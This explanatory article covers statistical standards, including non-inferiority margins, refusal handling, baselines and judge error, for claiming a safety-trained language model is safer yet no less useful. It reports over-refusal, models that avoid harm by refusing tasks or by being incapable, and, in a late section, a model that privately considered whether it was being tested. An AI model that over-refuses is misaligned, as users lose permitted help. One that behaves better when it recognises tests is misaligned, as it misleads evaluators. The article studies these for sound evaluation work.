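# Statistical standards for claiming a model is both safer and no less useful

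## What the claim says and the statistics needed to judge it

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually give a model extra training to make it safer. For example, they may train it to refuse requests for help with a crime or to resist attempts to trick it into complying. Such training can also make the model worse at ordinary work like mathematics or programming. Papers that present a new safety method therefore tend to report scores on tests of both safety and usefulness, and many conclude that the model became safer and stayed as useful as before. The general form of this joint claim is that a changed model is safer than its baseline model (the same model without the safety change) and not meaningfully less useful.

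Papers word this claim in similar ways. *SafeSteer* (2026), whose training method needs only 100 harmful samples, reports the highest safety score among the methods compared "while preserving general capability". *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that its method strengthens safety "while largely preserving broad abilities". *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes better safety together with "competitive general capabilities", and *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses much the same sentence but mentions capability first.

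The two parts of the claim need different evidence. A developer can show that a model is safer by finding a difference in safety, but showing that it is no less useful requires evidence that usefulness didn't change, or didn't change enough to matter. Words like "preserving" don't specify how much change would matter. The biggest drop on any general benchmark in *SafeEvo* was 1.44 percentage points. The *PolicyAlign* method took one model from 51.70 to 51.25 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Whether such a drop counts as preserving usefulness depends on how much loss the model's users could accept and how precisely the benchmark measured it.

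### The alignment tax

Researchers call the capability or usefulness lost through a safety measure the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term's early meaning covered more than lost performance, which is the only part the joint claim concerns. The EA Forum's entry defines the tax as any additional cost of making an AI system aligned (making it pursue what people intend), and the Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* includes developer time and computing power as well as lost performance.

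In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues tested whether alignment makes models less capable. They reported that simple alignment techniques did "not compromise the performance of large models", which is the "no less useful" half of the joint claim. Three months later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers, and its scores fell on several public datasets. Mixing some of the original training material back in reversed most of the drop, although the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests.

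Ouyang and colleagues also explained that a technique with a high alignment tax might never be adopted, because people have a reason to use the unaligned version if it is more capable. The Alignment Forum page points out that if the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) repeats the argument for current methods. The argument gives researchers a respectable motive for wanting to show that a method doesn't reduce capability, but it also means that they gain from finding no loss, much as they gain from finding an improvement in safety.

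Safety training can make a model much less useful. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to refuse harmful requests outright. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. The loss can also be small, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together but not assuming that a loss is unavoidable. A fall of 39 points is obvious without statistics, but a change of a point or less is hard to judge.

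*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the evaluation score before safety training minus the score after it. Both scores come from a limited number of questions, and a different set of questions would have given a different result.

### Sampling error, intervals and tests

Sampling error is the difference between a model's score on the questions in a test and the score it would get on all questions of that kind. If a model would answer 70% of all such questions correctly, its score on a random set of 100 will fall between about 61% and 79% in 95 out of 100 tries. With 2,000 questions, the range narrows to between about 68% and 72%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

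A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the measured value. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering students, defines a 95% confidence interval as one that would contain the true value about 95% of the time if researchers repeated the experiment many times. Judging the joint claim requires the interval around the difference between the two models. Here that difference is always the changed model minus the baseline, so a negative number on a usefulness test is a loss.

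A statistical test uses the same information to decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, the position the researcher hopes to refute. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The test rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value is small. A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction, while a one-sided test checks in only one, such as whether the new model is better.

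A test can support a false claim, which is a type I error, or fail to support a true one. Its power is the probability that it supports a true claim. Researchers choose the type I error rate, usually 2.5% for a one-sided test. This matches a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. Power depends mostly on the size of the true difference and the number of questions the models answer.

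### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Drug regulators have long dealt with claims that a new treatment is about as good as an old one. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which the agency issued as a draft for public comment, explains the options by where the 95% interval lies. A trial shows superiority if the whole interval lies above zero. It shows non-inferiority if the whole interval lies above a number somewhat below zero. The distance from zero to that number is the margin, the largest loss that would still count as "no less useful". (How to choose it is a question of its own, but the choice has to come before the results.)

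A non-inferiority test uses the same arithmetic as a superiority test but a different null hypothesis. If *d* is the true difference and *m* is the margin, the null hypothesis in an ordinary test for a difference is *d* = 0, while in a non-inferiority test it is *d* ≤ −*m*, an unacceptable loss. Claiming non-inferiority requires rejecting that hypothesis. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) uses this approach to compare two predictive models when the new one is simpler or cheaper and only needs to be not meaningfully worse.

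The conclusion depends on the lower end of the interval for the difference in usefulness. If it is above zero, the changed model is more useful. If it is at or below zero but above minus the margin, any loss is acceptably small. If it is at or below minus the margin, the data have not ruled out an unacceptable loss. The table gives invented intervals for a margin of 2 points, and its second and third rows both illustrate the second case.

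| 95% interval for the difference (points) | Ordinary two-sided test | Verdict with a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 to +1.9 | Significant gain | Superior |
| −1.1 to +1.4 | Not significant | Non-inferior |
| −1.6 to −0.4 | Significant loss | Non-inferior |
| −3.1 to +0.7 | Not significant | Non-inferiority not shown |

The ordinary test gives the same answer in the second and fourth rows, although the fourth interval includes a loss of three points. In the third row, it detects a loss smaller than the margin. The same thing happened in a real study. *NOLLI* (2026) used puzzles in English and Korean to test whether models do equally well in both languages. An ordinary test detected a difference for four of twelve models, but each difference was at most 4.8 points, within the margin of 10 that the study had set. The verdict depends on the margin, and a gap of 4.8 points would have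 failed with a margin of 2.

In large samples, effects far too small to matter are often statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, notes that this will happen at its sample size of more than eleven thousand paired trials.

Equivalence is a stricter standard than non-inferiority. It requires the whole interval to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin, so that the changed model is neither much worse nor much better. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies it to models that are compressed to save memory and are supposed to behave like the originals. Singh allows a 5% error rate for each of the two one-sided tests, which corresponds to a 90% interval, while the European guideline uses 2.5% and 95%. The joint claim requires superiority on safety but only non-inferiority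 on usefulness, because it is not a problem if the safer model is also more capable.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

Papers often support the claim that a model is no less useful with an ordinary test that found no significant difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe an early example of this mistake from medicine, a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance even if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. The result was not significant, and they concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

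The same thing happens with benchmarks, and it is easy to calculate how often. Suppose that safety training really does lower a model's accuracy from 70% to 67%, and that each model answers its own random set of questions. With 200 questions each, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has about a 10% chance of detecting the loss. In the other nine cases out of ten, the developer can truthfully write that there was no significant difference. With 2,000 questions each, the chance of detection is about 53%, and with 10,000 it is over 99%. The loss is three points throughout. (Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the numbers needed, often by a lot.)

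A developer who wants to report no loss is therefore better off with a small benchmark under the ordinary test. A non-inferiority test reverses this incentive, because passing it requires a precise estimate. If two models are both truly 70% accurate and the margin is 2 points, they would pass only about 6% of the time with 200 questions each, because the confidence interval extends roughly 9 points on either side of the estimated difference. With 10,000 questions each, they would pass about 87% of the time.

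Singh gives a real example from model compression. Two ways of shrinking the same model scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, a gap of 0.58 points. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.24 to +1.34. It includes zero, so an ordinary test would show no significant difference, but it also includes losses larger than the 2-point margin Singh had declared. Singh calculates that an equivalence test with that margin would have needed about 2,730 problems, even if the two versions were equally accurate. The results do not show that the versions differ in accuracy, but the test was too small to establish that they are equivalent.

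Failing to detect a loss does not prove that there was none, even when the test is sensitive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) presents a test for detecting damage to a model after optimization. On some models it can detect a 0.3% fall in accuracy, but the paper warns that a model that barely passes may still have lost a little. Krishnamachari notes that a non-significant result is consistent both with methods that perform equally well and with a test that had too little power. The p-value alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but an interval can once there is a margin to compare it with.

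### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a baseline model, B, safety training to produce a new model, S. The developer then runs both models on the same two tests.

| Test | Items | Baseline model B | Safety-trained model S | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts complied with | 1,000 | 12.0% (120) | 8.0% (80) | −4.0 points |
| Questions answered correctly | 2,000 | 70.0% (1,400) | 69.2% (1,384) | −0.8 points |

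The developer claims that S is safer than B and just as useful. It reports "no significant loss (p = 0.26)" in usefulness, based on an ordinary two-sided test that compares the two models question by question.

The p-value means that if safety training had made no difference to accuracy, about 26% of such tests would still show a gap of at least 0.8 points in either direction. It does not mean that there is a 26% chance that S is as good as B. Sixteen more wrong answers out of 2,000 could well be luck, but the true loss could also be larger than 0.8 points, because sampling error can shrink an observed decline as well as create one. To tell whether the developer is right, a reader would need to know how much accuracy S could lose before its users minded and how far below −0.8 the interval extends, and the write-up gives neither.

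## Choosing the baseline and the two endpoints

The developer in the running example reported a change of −4.0 points on harmful prompts and −0.8 points on ordinary questions. Before calculating an interval around either number, the developer has to define what that number estimates, because the definition can turn a loss into a gain. An accuracy of 69.2% could be the share of correct answers among all questions, or only among the questions S doesn't refuse. The baseline could be last year's model or the same model without the safety training.

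### Estimands

In clinical trials, the estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The standard account is the International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). An estimand summarises what the outcomes would be in the same patients under each treatment. Doctors usually can't observe this directly, because a patient who takes one drug can't also have taken the other. Developers can compare two models more directly by giving both the same question.

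ICH lists four attributes of an estimand and deals separately with events that interfere with the measurement. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, counts the handling of those events as a fifth attribute and recommends a separate estimand for each outcome. The joint claim therefore needs at least two. For the running example, they could look like this:

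| Attribute | In a drug trial | Safety of S | Usefulness of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with the disease | Harmful requests that users might send | Questions that users ask |
| Treatments | New drug and comparator | S and B with the same settings | S and B with the same settings |
| Endpoint | Recovery | Whether the model complies | Whether the answer is correct |
| Summary | Difference in recovery rates | Difference in the percentage complied with | Difference in the percentage correct |
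| Interfering events | Stopping the drug | Count garbled replies separately from refusals | Count refusals and unusable answers as wrong |

The population is easy to neglect because benchmarks are ready-made. The European Medicines Agency expects a trial comparing a new drug with an existing one to use a population relevant to the intended conclusion. If most of a model's users write code, a school mathematics test is weak evidence of whether the model has become less useful to them.

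### Refusals, timeouts and unparseable answers

ICH uses the term "intercurrent events" for events that happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. A typical example is a patient stopping a drug because of side effects. The closest parallel for a safety-trained model is refusing an ordinary question, which leaves no answer to score and may be a result of the safety training.

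Suppose that B refused 20 of the 2,000 questions in the running example and that S refused the same 20 plus another 40. B answered 30 of those 40 correctly. The change in usefulness then depends on the rule for refusals:

| Rule for refusals | B | S | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 70.0% (1,400 of 2,000) | 69.2% (1,384 of 2,000) | −0.8 points |
| Drop each model's own refusals | 70.7% (1,400 of 1,980) | 71.3% (1,384 of 1,940) | +0.6 points |
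| Keep only questions both models answered | 70.6% (1,370 of 1,940) | 71.3% (1,384 of 1,940) | +0.7 points |

On the questions that both models answered, S got 14 more right than B. But S refused 30 questions that B got right, so its users get 16 fewer correct answers overall. Excluding refusals hides this loss because it removes the questions on which safety training made the model less useful.

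*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of language models that grade text, ran into the same problem. One grading model declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none, given identical prompts. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a model answered, so analyzing only the answered items would have meant selecting items based on an effect of the rewording. The paper therefore adds worst-case bounds, which show how far the missing answers could move the result. In the running example, the bounds on the change in accuracy would run from −1.8 points, if B would have answered all its refused questions correctly and S none, to +2.2 points in the reverse case. This range is too wide to settle a dispute about a point or two.

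ICH warns against a similar comparison in medicine. Patients who stop taking a new drug often differ from those who stop taking the old one, so comparing the two groups mixes the effects of the drugs with differences between the patients. One solution is a composite strategy, which makes stopping the drug part of the outcome. If the outcome is success or failure, stopping because of side effects counts as "another mode of failure".

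Counting a refusal as a wrong answer follows the same logic, and it suits a claim about usefulness because a user who gets no answer has not been helped. A developer may also want to know how accurate S is when it does answer, but that is a different estimand and can't show that S is no less useful. The results should include the number of refusals by each model, however refusals are scored. The European Medicines Agency asks drug trials to report the equivalent events, because a difference in how often they occur can itself be a difference between the treatments.

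Timeouts that have nothing to do with the model, such as when a busy server drops a request, need a different rule because they are ordinary missing data. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals in biological research, lost 6 of 13,395 trials to such errors and checked that they were not systematic. But a timeout that happens because safety training made S write much longer answers should count as a failure if users would face the same limit.

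Answers are often unparseable because the scoring software fails to find the final answer in a longer text. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bug in this step that created a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, so the bug would have gone unnoticed unless someone read the responses. The post also describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics test and got different results, which they traced to how they parsed the output and how long they let the answers run.

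Safety training can change how a model phrases its answers, so a parser written for B may fail more often on S. A developer can check by reading a sample of each model's parsing failures. If a person can find the answer in those responses, the parser needs fixing and both models need rescoring.

### The baseline

To measure how much usefulness a model lost through safety training, the developer needs a baseline, B, that differs from the changed model, S, only in that training. The two models should otherwise be trained the same way, and they should be tested with the same instructions, sampling randomness and limit on answer length. If the developer adds new mathematics problems to the training of S along with the safety examples, improvement from the problems can hide a loss from the safety examples, so B would need to be trained on the same problems.

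A weaker or older baseline can hide a loss. If the developer's previous model scored 67%, S would look 2.2 points better, even though the safety training had reduced its accuracy by 0.8 points.

The results of Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show how large this effect can be. They studied fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task and can weaken a model's safety. They used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights, and SafeLoRA, which adjusts those weights afterwards to preserve the original safety behaviour. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics:

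| Version | Accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest SafeLoRA version is safer than the original model and 3.8 points more accurate. But it is 18.7 points less accurate than the LoRA version, which had the same kind of fine-tuning without the safety step. Safety and accuracy need to be measured against the same baseline, because otherwise a developer could make both look good by reporting the 4.4-point safety gain over LoRA and the 3.8-point accuracy gain over the original.

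The versions in the table are not perfectly matched, because the researchers chose each from several training runs, the LoRA version for its accuracy and the SafeLoRA version for having the lowest rate of harm. The most accurate SafeLoRA version lost only 0.7 points, so much of the 18.7-point loss comes from the choice of version. The paper reports both SafeLoRA versions, but a developer who took the safety result from one and the accuracy from the other would be claiming a combination that no single version produced.

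Sometimes another comparison is more relevant to users. For a claim about how a drug performs against an alternative, the European Medicines Agency usually prefers the best available treatment as the comparator. Similarly, a developer could compare S with the product it will replace to learn whether customers lose anything by upgrading. The result would support a claim about the upgrade but not about the safety training.

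### The parts of usefulness

Usefulness depends on at least three things. Capability is how well a model performs tasks, such as solving problems or writing working code. Over-refusal is refusing harmless requests. Quality covers whatever else makes an answer good, such as being complete, clear and free of needless warnings. Safety training can worsen any of these without affecting the others. A model can keep its mathematics score and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program, or it can give a correct answer after three paragraphs of warnings.

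The evidence a developer needs depends on the wording of the claim.

| Wording | What the developer needs to test |
|---|---|
| "No loss of capability" | Tasks that cover the abilities in question |
| "No more over-refusal" | Harmless requests, including ones that resemble harmful requests |
| "Answers just as good" | Ratings by people, or by a judge checked against them, who don't know which model wrote each answer |
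| "Just as useful" or "just as helpful" | All three |

The developer in the running example said that S was just as useful but tested only whether its answers were correct. Even a very precise result would support only the narrower claim that S answers questions like those in the test about as accurately as B. A developer who wants to make the broader claim has to test each part of usefulness separately, because an average could hide a loss in one part behind a gain in another.

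Over-refusal is hard to measure with ordinary harmless questions, since most models answer nearly all of them. *RefusalBench* uses 141 prompts about protein design in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group ask for the same kind of work, but the biological target is benign in one, borderline in another and potentially dangerous in the third. A difference in refusals within a group should therefore come from the target. The benchmark also includes prompts that a model should refuse. Without these, a model could get a perfect score for over-refusal by never refusing anything.

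The type of quality rating affects how small a decline the test can detect. The European Medicines Agency recommends using a sensitive endpoint to compare two treatments, even if it is not the most clinically relevant one, and advises against turning a continuous measure into success or failure. A rating from 1 to 10 can show that answers have become slightly worse even when nearly all of them would still count as acceptable.

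### When a model looks safe because it is incapable

A model can avoid doing harm by doing very little. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that found no confirmed sabotage by the models. But two of the models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, often refused the tasks. A model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it, so those refusals are weak evidence about what the model would do if it accepted.

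Inability is harder to recognise than refusal. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate a smartphone for a user. They collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the agent's next action could cause harm. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen shows a page selling a subscription. The safe action is to ask before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscription button. An agent that leaves the page or taps somewhere irrelevant does neither, so no payment goes through, but it has not shown that it would have asked.

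The researchers tested eight agents and classified every action as safe, unsafe or not useful. Their main analysis covers the 684 moments that software could score. The results for four agents show why the third category matters:

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | No useful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% |
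| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

AutoGLM had the second-lowest rate of unsafe actions of the eight agents, ahead of Gemini. If only harm were measured, it would count as harmless 90.5% of the time, even though it chose the safe action at only 19.0% of the moments.

Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots from 200 of the cases, so the agents could no longer see what was on the phone. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of no useful action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Judged by unsafe actions alone, removing the screenshots would look like a safety improvement of more than two thirds.

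The third category depends partly on the scoring rules, because an agent might do something sensible that the researchers had not listed as safe. They identified 98 cases in which the agent had asked the user for help and counted them as safe, which raised no agent's safe rate by more than 4.8 points. They also calculated each agent's safe rate over only the moments when it took a safe or an unsafe action, which gives AutoGLM a respectable 66.7%. But AutoGLM took one of those actions at only 28.5% of the moments, and those may have been easier than the rest, which is the same problem that dropping refusals creates.

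A usefulness test can catch a model that has become safer by becoming less capable, but only if it covers the same kind of work as the safety test. A phone agent could keep its score on written mathematics questions after losing its ability to read a screen. The developer should also test ordinary phone tasks and check that safe actions increase as unsafe ones decrease.

### How the judge and the format affect the result

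Safety tests often produce thousands of free-text responses, so developers commonly use another language model as a judge. The judge's verdicts are then part of the endpoint. If the judge makes different mistakes on the two models' answers, the results can show a safety gain or loss that does not exist.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions replied to everything, including these prompts, with a single letter or word. The main judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so its scores showed a loss of safety when the models had become less capable. The researchers recommend measuring whether responses are coherent alongside any safety score.

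The conclusion also changed with the benchmark. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was less harmful than the original on one set of prompts and more harmful on another. For a smaller Llama model, the trend depended on the judge. As training went on, Llama Guard classified fewer responses as harmful, while a judge that looked for compliance classified more as harmful. Both results could be right, because a model can answer a dangerous request with harmless general information. A claim that a model is "safer" should therefore specify whether the model refuses more often or causes less harm.

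A judge can also misestimate the size of an effect even when it gets the direction right. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt telling a model to list the evidence it has and lacks before answering a medical question, and not to give a firm diagnosis if the evidence is insufficient. Four models each answered 300 questions with an ordinary prompt and again with the new one, which gave 1,200 pairs of answers. The safety endpoint was unsafe overconfidence, roughly a firm diagnosis or treatment plan that the evidence doesn't support.

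When the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, scored the answers, unsafe overconfidence fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 21.8 to 27.7 points. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same answers, the reduction was only 13.1 points. That is well outside the interval, which covers sampling error but not the choice of judge. Of all the responses both judges scored, the main judge alone labeled 1,147 unsafe, and the second judge alone labeled 15.

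Doctors who didn't know the judges' verdicts mostly sided with the second judge. In a sample of 120 answers, they considered 6.7% unsafe, while the main judge flagged 44%. In another sample, chosen to contain more unsafe answers, the main judge flagged all six that most of the doctors considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones.

These error rates help to explain the gap. If *p* is the true share of unsafe answers, *a* the share of those that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the judge will flag *ap* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all answers. When *a* and *f* are the same for both prompts, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *a* − *f*, so equal error rates make the two versions look more alike than they are. With *a* = 1.00 and *f* = 0.45, a measured reduction of 24.7 points would require a true reduction of about 45 points, which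 is hard to reconcile with doctors considering only 6.7% of the answers unsafe. The judge probably flagged more safe answers under the ordinary prompt, which would have inflated the measured reduction. A developer can look for this by having people check the judge on each model's answers separately.

The prompt changed the models' behaviour. When Afrasyab tried other prompts with the same section headings but different instructions, the rate of unsafe overconfidence ranged from 23% to 80%, so the headings alone did not determine the judge's ratings.

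The safety endpoint had another weakness, because it counted declining to diagnose as safe even when the model had enough information. Afrasyab therefore measured accuracy on 330 pairs of answers to cases that did contain enough information. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, but the loss varied greatly by model:

| Model | Reduction in unsafe overconfidence (main judge) | Change in correct diagnoses |
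|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 points | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 points | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 points | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 points | −58 points |

The prompt might support a joint claim for GPT-5.5, but clearly not for Gemini. The overall loss of 30 points does not represent the change in either model. It also depends on how many cases each model contributed, since the unweighted average of the four changes is a loss of only 19 points. A single automated judge produced the accuracy figures, and the doctors did not check it. Afrasyab founded the company that funded the study, although the company has no connection to the models' developers.

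The two models being compared also need the same question format and the same scoring, because both can affect the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the paper behind the LessWrong post, tested five models on the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. In the open-ended format, the models scored 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias (the post had put this gap at 16.2 points) and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. Gringras also found that using a simple keyword classifier to detect refusals would have changed four of five findings and reversed some of them.

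Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, its Mythos Preview model privately considered whether it was being tested. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown. If safety training makes a model better at recognising tests, part of its measured safety gain may not carry over to real use.

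## Setting the largest acceptable loss of usefulness

The developer in the running example now has a baseline, B, and measures usefulness as the share of questions answered correctly, counting refusals as wrong. S scored 0.8 points lower than B on that measure. Whether S is still "no less useful" depends on the margin, which the developer has to be able to defend. A margin of 10 points would let models with serious losses pass, while almost no model could pass with a margin of 0.1 points, because few benchmarks are large enough to measure so small a loss.

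The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has published guidance on choosing margins since 2005. Under its 2025 draft, which is meant to replace that guidance, a margin can be justified statistically, by preserving a fraction of the existing treatment's proven advantage, or clinically, by how much loss patients would accept. The agency took comments until 31 May 2026, and its web page still listed the guideline as a draft in August.

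### Keeping part of a proven advantage

The statistical justification comes from drug trials in which giving patients a placebo would be unethical. To show that a new drug works, the company instead compares it with an existing one that beat placebo in earlier trials. If the new drug is worse than the existing one by less than the existing one's advantage over placebo, the new drug must still be better than placebo.

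In the agency's worked example, the existing drug beat placebo by 13 points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 16. The true advantage could be as small as 10, so a new drug that lost 10 points might be no better than placebo. That makes 10 the largest possible margin. As a safeguard, the company might keep at least 60% of the advantage, which leaves 40% of 10, or 4 points, as the margin. In general, if *L* is the lower end of the historical interval and *q* is the fraction to keep, the margin is (1 − *q*) × *L*. The new drug scores 5 points higher than the existing one, with an interval of −1 to +11, so it passes because −1 is above −4.

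This is the fixed-margin method, which turns the earlier trials into one number before the new trial starts. The alternative, the synthesis method, combines the old and new results in a single calculation. In the example, it adds 40% of the historical effect (5.2) to the new drug's 5-point lead and checks whether the interval around the total lies above zero. The interval runs from 4.1 to 16.3, so the drug passes again. The fixed-margin method is stricter because it uses the unfavourable end of both intervals. To compare the new drug with placebo, it adds the two standard errors (the typical sizes of the sampling error), which gives 3.06 + 1.53 = 4.59. The synthesis method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 3.42. But the joint claim needs a fixed margin, because the synthesis method never produces a margin in points, and without one nobody can ask patients whether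 they would accept the loss.

Both methods assume that the existing drug's advantage over placebo is about the same in the new trial as in the old ones, which is called the constancy assumption. Suppose general care has improved and the drug now beats placebo by only 3 points. A new drug that is 3.5 points worse than the existing one would then be worse than placebo, but it could still pass with a margin of 4. Requiring the new drug to keep a larger fraction of the advantage gives some protection, and the agency asks for a stricter margin when a company expects the assumption to fail.

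For a language model, the closest thing to a placebo is the model that B replaced. Suppose B scored 8 points higher on these questions than its predecessor, with an interval of 5 to 11. Requiring a new model to keep 60% of the lower end gives a margin of 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. If B's true advantage is still at least 5 points, a new model that loses less than 2 points is still more than 3 points better than the predecessor, so customers keep at least 60% of what they gained from the last upgrade.

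The advantage may not hold if the developer has since changed the questions, the prompts or the scoring. Singh gives an extreme example, in which a different filter for extracting the final answer moved one model's score on grade-school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's output was identical. A developer can check the assumption more easily than a drug company can. The agency considers a trial with the new drug, the existing drug and a placebo scientifically ideal, but such trials are often hard to justify ethically, whereas running an old model again harms nobody. A developer that still has the predecessor can compare it with B under the new conditions, before testing S, and set the margin from that result.

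### What loss users would accept

A 2-point margin from this calculation supports the claim that S is better than B's predecessor. The developer wants to make the stronger claim that S is no less useful than B. The agency requires a clinical justification for that kind of claim and doesn't accept the fraction as a substitute, because a drug's large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable.

The margin depends on the choice of reference. If the questions were multiple-choice with four options, the developer could compare B with random guessing instead of the predecessor. B's advantage would then be 45 points, with a lower end of about 43, and keeping 60% of the lower figure would allow a loss of 17 points. The fraction to keep is also a matter of judgment. With the predecessor as the reference, keeping 50% would give a margin of 2.5 points, and keeping 80% would give 1 point.

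The agency recommends finding out what patients would accept by looking at earlier trials in which researchers judged a difference of a given size irrelevant, and by consulting experts or patient representatives. It expects the margin to be smaller than the smallest difference patients consider important. A developer could look at which past updates drew complaints from customers, or ask customers directly. Customers will find a question about failed tasks easier to answer than one about benchmark points.

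A loss of 2 points is one more failure in every 50 questions. Someone who asks B ten questions a day gets about three wrong answers a day. A 2-point loss would raise that to about 3.2, or one more wrong answer per working week. If it takes ten minutes to notice the mistake and redo the work, that person loses ten minutes a week. For a company that processes 100,000 invoices a month, the same loss means 2,000 more errors a month. If each error costs $15 to fix, the company pays another $30,000 a month.

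Given such costs, the margin is the extra cost a user would accept per task divided by the cost of one failure. If the company would accept 10 cents more per invoice, its margin is 0.10 / 15, or about 0.7 percentage points. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, use a related calculation for software that either acts on a model's decision or passes the case to a person. They count how many extra human reviews a stricter rule requires for each wrong action it avoids. The stricter rule is worthwhile if a wrong action costs more than that many reviews. Brom and Weigang point out that statistics can't determine which error is worse, and that whoever is accountable for the process should decide.

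Benchmark points don't always translate so directly into failed tasks. Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps in a row and safety training lowers its success rate on each step from 99% to 98%. If the steps fail independently, its success rate on the whole task falls from about 82% to 67%. A margin for such an agent should apply to its success rate on whole tasks.

Small losses can also add up. If a developer releases five safety updates and each one lowers usefulness by 1.5 points, every update might pass a test with a 2-point margin, but the total loss would be 7.5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that its own bounds also don't constrain losses that accumulate over repeated generations of a system. Comparing each release with a fixed older model, as well as with the previous release, would reveal the total loss.

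In the running example, suppose most users ask everyday questions and can easily try again. Before testing S, the developer asks a sample of them, and they say one more wrong answer a week would not matter. The practical justification then supports the same 2 points as the statistical one. If the users had accepted only 1 point, the margin would be 1 point, because it has to satisfy both justifications.

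### Scores near the ceiling and rare refusals

A loss of the same number of points can be small for one model and large for another. The table shows the effect of a 2-point loss at three levels of accuracy. The last column gives the loss that would raise the number of wrong answers by the same proportion as in the first row.

| Baseline accuracy | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after a 2-point loss | Increase in wrong answers | Loss that adds 6.7% more wrong answers |
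|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 32% | 6.7% | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 0.67 points |
| 98% | 2% | 4% | 100% | 0.13 points |

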